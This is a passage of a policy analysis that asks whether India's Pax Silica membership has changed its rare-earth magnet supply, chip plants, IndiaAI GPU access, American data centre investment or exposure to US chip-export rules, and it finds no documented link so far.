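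Pax Silica could help Indian magnet factories obtain rare earths. Australia is a founding signatory, and the Australian company Lynas is the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China. But there is no sign yet of a Pax Silica agreement to supply the factories.

The scheme also solves only part of the original problem, because Indian ore contains very little dysprosium and terbium. To make magnets for electric-car motors, the new factories will have to import these metals or use a magnet design that needs less of them.

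In July 2026, after the signing, NAN GreenMet announced a magnet plant at Naidupeta in Andhra Pradesh, according to Hsiao (2026) in *NAN GreenMet to invest US$130M in India's first integrated rare earth magnet*. The company plans to invest ₹1,250 crore and start commercial production in the first quarter of 2028. It is not among the four reported winners of the government scheme, so the timing of the announcement could reflect greater confidence in the Indian market, though no link to Pax Silica has emerged.

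None of these factories has changed India's imports yet. In September 2026 Business Standard put China's share of India's supply of rare-earth magnets and related materials at 80–90%. That estimate covers a different group of products from the official figure of 90% for metal magnets in the year to March 2025. The two figures are too close, and too different in scope, to show that dependence has fallen.

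### The approved chip plants

India had approved twelve chip projects by mid-2026, with a planned investment of about ₹164,000 crore ($17 billion). *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a statement on the prime minister's website, lists one plant for silicon fabrication, one for silicon carbide, one for gallium nitride displays, and nine for packaging. Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi had started commercial production, and the government expected one more plant to start in 2026.

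| Plant | What it does | Approved | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Sanand | Assembles and tests memory chips | June 2023 | In production |
| Tata Electronics, Dholera | Fabricates silicon chips | February 2024 | Due in 2028 |
| Tata Electronics, Assam | Assembles and tests chips | February 2024 | Not yet in commercial production |
| CG Semi, Sanand | Assembles and tests chips | February 2024 | In production |
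| Kaynes, Sanand | Assembles and tests chips | September 2024 | In production |
| Crystal Matrix, Dholera | Makes gallium nitride wafers and LED displays | Spring 2026 | Approved |
| Suchi Semicon, Surat | Assembles and tests simple power components | Spring 2026 | Approved |

All three plants in production package chips that other factories have fabricated. They have expanded India's previously small role in packaging and given workers experience of clean rooms and quality control. But they do not make India less dependent on foreign fabrication. Micron's plant in Sanand, for example, would have nothing to package if the company's overseas factories stopped sending it finished wafers.

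Tata's factory at Dholera in Gujarat will be India's first commercial silicon fab, built with technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC. The government says Indian fabrication will start in the range of 28 to 110 nanometres. Smaller numbers generally mean newer technology, and 28-nanometre chips first went on sale around 2011. Older chips like these are still useful in cars, appliances and telecom equipment, and China is the largest producer of them. They cannot replace AI processors, which need manufacturing technology several generations newer.

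India's central government pays 50% of the cost of a chip plant, whatever generation of technology it uses, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves modifications in Programme for Development of Semiconductors and Display Manufacturing*. It pays *pari passu*, or in step with the company's own spending, so a company cannot collect the subsidy and then abandon the plant. Gujarat added another 20% for Micron's plant, leaving the company to provide about $825 million of the $2.75 billion cost.

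Half of the twelve projects' planned investment would be about ₹82,000 crore, slightly more than the first phase's budget of ₹76,000 crore, which The Pioneer reported in *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). The two sums may not cover the same costs, but the first phase had evidently committed most of its money.

Crystal Matrix is a better test of Pax Silica's influence than Micron or Tata, because the cabinet approved it after India signed. According to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves two more semiconductor manufacturing units*, the company will make displays from gallium nitride, a compound that emits light efficiently and also works well in power electronics. At Dholera it will grow thin layers of the material on six-inch wafers, a process called epitaxy. It will then make the layers into tiny red, green and blue LEDs and assemble these into display modules.

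The plant should produce 24,000 sets of wafers a year and 72,000 square metres of display panels, enough for about 86,000 televisions with 55-inch screens, though the company also has phones, car dashboards and smart glasses in mind. The company will also offer some of its gallium nitride processing to other companies. This could eventually matter for data centres, which can use gallium nitride in efficient power supplies, but the government's statement covers only displays and their wafers.

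The cabinet approved Crystal Matrix together with Suchi Semicon, whose plant in Surat will package about 1.03 billion components a year for cars, industrial machines and consumer goods. The two companies plan to invest ₹3,936 crore, or 2.4% of the investment in the twelve projects, and employ 2,230 skilled workers.

Crystal Matrix meets only the first part of the test. The cabinet approved the plant after 20 February, but its statement presents the plant as a result of the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's chip programme, and doesn't mention Pax Silica, an American partner or a foreign investor. Companies also have to apply long before the cabinet decides, so the approval date is weak evidence of when the project began.

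### Semicon 2.0

The second phase of the mission, called Semicon 2.0, has a budget of ₹127,500 crore, or about $13 billion. The government announced the programme in its annual budget on 1 February 2026, and the cabinet approved it on 15 July. ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026) reported that the government expects the programme to attract around ₹400,000 crore of investment and lead to ₹200,000 crore of chip production while it runs.

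The new phase tries to fill gaps left by the first. It will subsidise makers of chip machinery, chemicals and gases, as well as fabs and packaging plants. It will also support research on more advanced chips and help Indian companies develop their own designs, since foreign companies own most of the chips designed in India.

The design programme has made a modest start. Its first phase gave financial support to 24 design projects and design software to 105 companies, while 315 universities have trained about 68,000 students. The Pioneer reported that supported designers had completed 23 tape-outs, in which a finished design is sent to a factory for production. A tape-out shows that a team can complete a chip, but does not establish that there is a market for it. The designers used other companies' foundries, so they still needed foreign capacity.

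The government wants India to meet 75% of its own chip demand by 2030, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). This looks unrealistic if it refers to chips fabricated in India. The first silicon fab is not due until 2028, and India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0* allows each project up to six years, so a fab approved in 2027 could still be under construction in 2033. The target is more plausible if it includes foreign chips packaged in India, but then it would be a poor measure of independence.

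Semicon 2.0 could still benefit from Pax Silica. India needs chipmaking machines and chemicals from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which are all members. The cabinet's statement mentions cooperation with research centres abroad and describes supply-chain resilience as a benefit for national security. But it doesn't mention Pax Silica, and the announcement came 19 days before India signed.

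### Processors under the IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore. Its largest part gives Indian researchers and startups cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used to train and run AI models. Private companies buy the GPUs and compete to offer the lowest hourly price, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users.

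*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) puts the total at more than 38,000 GPUs and the price to users at about ₹65 an hour. Indian officials were already citing 38,000 in late 2025, so the pool seems to have grown little in the months after the signing. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 of the newer H200s. American companies designed the processors that the article names from that round.

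Few people are using this capacity. By August the government had approved 237 projects for 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 54 GPUs for a month. All 38,000 GPUs running nonstop would use up the total allocation in about ten days. The total may exclude time for the 20 Indian foundation models that the government supports separately, and training one large model can take millions of GPU-hours. Still, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

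Two weeks later the same newspaper, Business Standard, reported nearly the opposite in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), which found Indian AI builders struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true, because a startup training a large model needs hundreds of recent GPUs in one place for weeks at a time, while the mission's stock is spread over more than a dozen suppliers and includes older chips. Suppliers may also not have installed all the GPUs they promised. More access to American processors would therefore help some Indian companies, but it would not fix weak demand for the GPUs India already has.

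The government is changing its terms to keep suppliers in business. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance. If it bought every hour at the average lowest bid of about ₹115, it would spend around ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's budget. It will therefore have to buy less time, pay less per hour or find more money. Officials also want to let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers worldwide.

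Sahdev thinks the mission should buy data in India's many languages instead of computing power. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, whereas no foreign company will collect good data in those languages unless someone pays for it. If he is right, the American promise to cooperate on access to processors is worth less to India than most supporters of Pax Silica assume. The shortages reported in October count against his argument, since prices falling over the long term do not help a company that needs chips now. But the low use of the mission's own GPUs suggests that he is right to question whether hardware is the main obstacle for smaller projects.

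The Indian government has ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for a public data centre in Delhi, roughly equivalent to 1,100 H100s at the precision common in AI training. Separately, the National Supercomputing Mission has installed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Researchers use these machines for weather forecasting and other scientific work as well as AI. Scientific computing usually needs more precise arithmetic, so the two figures cannot be added together.

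### American data centres and the AI Exports Program

The largest new computing facilities in India will belong to American companies. In October 2025 Google announced a five-year, $15 billion investment in an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. In December Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and Amazon announced $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. Each sum is larger than the budget of Semicon 2.0. All three companies announced their plans before the first seven governments signed the declaration on 12 December 2025, so the original commitments cannot be credited to Pax Silica.

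These data centres will give Indian customers more computing power without giving India control of it. The companies can rent capacity to an Indian hospital or startup, but they choose the prices and must obey American law. Such access can end quickly, as it did when the June order cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models.

The American AI Exports Program could add to these investments. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the program. Groups of companies propose a full package for a particular market, including chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The department chooses priority packages, which federal agencies can then support with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. An Indian state government could, for example, buy a complete system for its hospitals instead of assembling one from separate suppliers.

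The programme has a stronger political connection to Pax Silica than any Indian scheme does. Helberg chaired a panel on American AI exports on the day of the signing, and the June statement refers to joint exports of AI technology. But the programme predates India's membership and is also open to buyers in other countries. No package for India appears to have been announced, so the signing has yet to produce any evident benefit through the programme.

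### American export rules for chips sold to India

The rules on buying American chips became clearer in November 2026. The Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the country tiers in a Biden-era rule, but most of that rule stayed in the regulations. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November formally removed most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). This gives India more legal certainty, but Washington removed the tiers for every country.

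The new rule restores older licence requirements for advanced chips going to countries that the United States considers risky for reasons of national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. India has been outside these groups since 2011. The rule also extends the requirements to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore, but not to India. An ordinary sale of AI processors to an Indian-owned company should therefore not require a licence on the basis of destination, regardless of quantity.

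India had this freedom before it signed. The Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that it was not enforcing the Biden rule's licence requirements based on destination (BIS, 2026). It still required licences for companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, so an Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company would need one.

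Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the four South-East Asian countries had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). If Chinese buyers moved their business to India, Washington could add India to the list in the same way.

The rule exempts qualifying American-owned companies from the new licence requirement in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. If India were added to the list, Google and Microsoft could keep equipping their Indian data centres while Indian cloud companies waited for licences. This would make India more dependent on the companies that Indian critics of Pax Silica already worry about.

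The part of the rule most likely to affect India applies worldwide. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A Chinese company that cannot import an AI processor can rent one over the internet, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

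The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings. It also covers a later change of use, so an Indian company could buy chips for domestic customers and still need permission to rent them to a Chinese customer.

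This restricts the Indian government's plan to let IndiaAI suppliers sell spare capacity anywhere in the world. A supplier with a thousand unused H100s may rent them to a company in Kenya or France, but not to a Chinese one without a licence. Suppliers that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November to continue. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no such restriction, but the United States can impose one because it controls the chips.

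The rule could still change, since the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also keeps American jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. India's position is favourable for now, but it depends on American regulations that the US government can change without consulting its Pax Silica partners.

### What the projects owe to Pax Silica

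The table shows the test result for each layer. "None found" means that no known government or company document ties the change to Pax Silica.

| Layer | Position in 2025 | Latest position in 2026 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet production | No large industry; subsidy scheme approved in November | Four companies chosen; Midwest commissioning a 500-tonne first phase | None found; scheme predates signing |
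| Magnet imports | 90% of metal magnets from China | 80–90% of rare-earth magnets and related materials from China | No measurable change |
| Chip fabrication | None at commercial scale; Tata fab approved | Tata fab due in 2028 | None found; approval predates signing |
| Chip packaging | Approved plants not yet in commercial production | Three plants in commercial production | None found; approvals predate signing |
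| New chip projects | Ten approved | Twelve approved, plus a larger second phase | None found; second phase announced before signing |
| IndiaAI processors | About 38,000 GPUs | More than 38,000, with 10,000 more planned | None found; mission dates from 2024 |
| American data centres | Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced large investments | Investment plans run to 2029–2030 | None found; plans predate signing |
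| Chip-export rules | Country tiers unenforced | Tiers formally removed; India outside the new licence list | None found; removal applies to all countries |
| AI Exports Program | Created by Trump's July order | No package for India known | Political link only; programme predates signing |

The strongest objection to this test is that it comes too early. A company that decided in March 2026 to build a refinery because of Pax Silica might still be looking for land in December. Membership may also have helped projects already under way in ways that a cabinet statement would rarely mention, for instance by making an American supplier more willing to send engineers or share a design.

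But the governments have good reasons to publicise any success. Helberg needs results to show Congress and the other Pax Silica members, and Modi's ministers have to answer accusations that India received nothing in return. If Pax Silica had secured processors for an Indian company or paid for part of a refinery, at least one government would probably have announced it.

India's magnet scheme is the most likely to produce evidence of a benefit from Pax Silica membership, because the new factories will soon need more neodymium than IREL planned to make. A contract with an Australian producer, or money from the Pax Silica Fund to expand Indian refining, would be such evidence.
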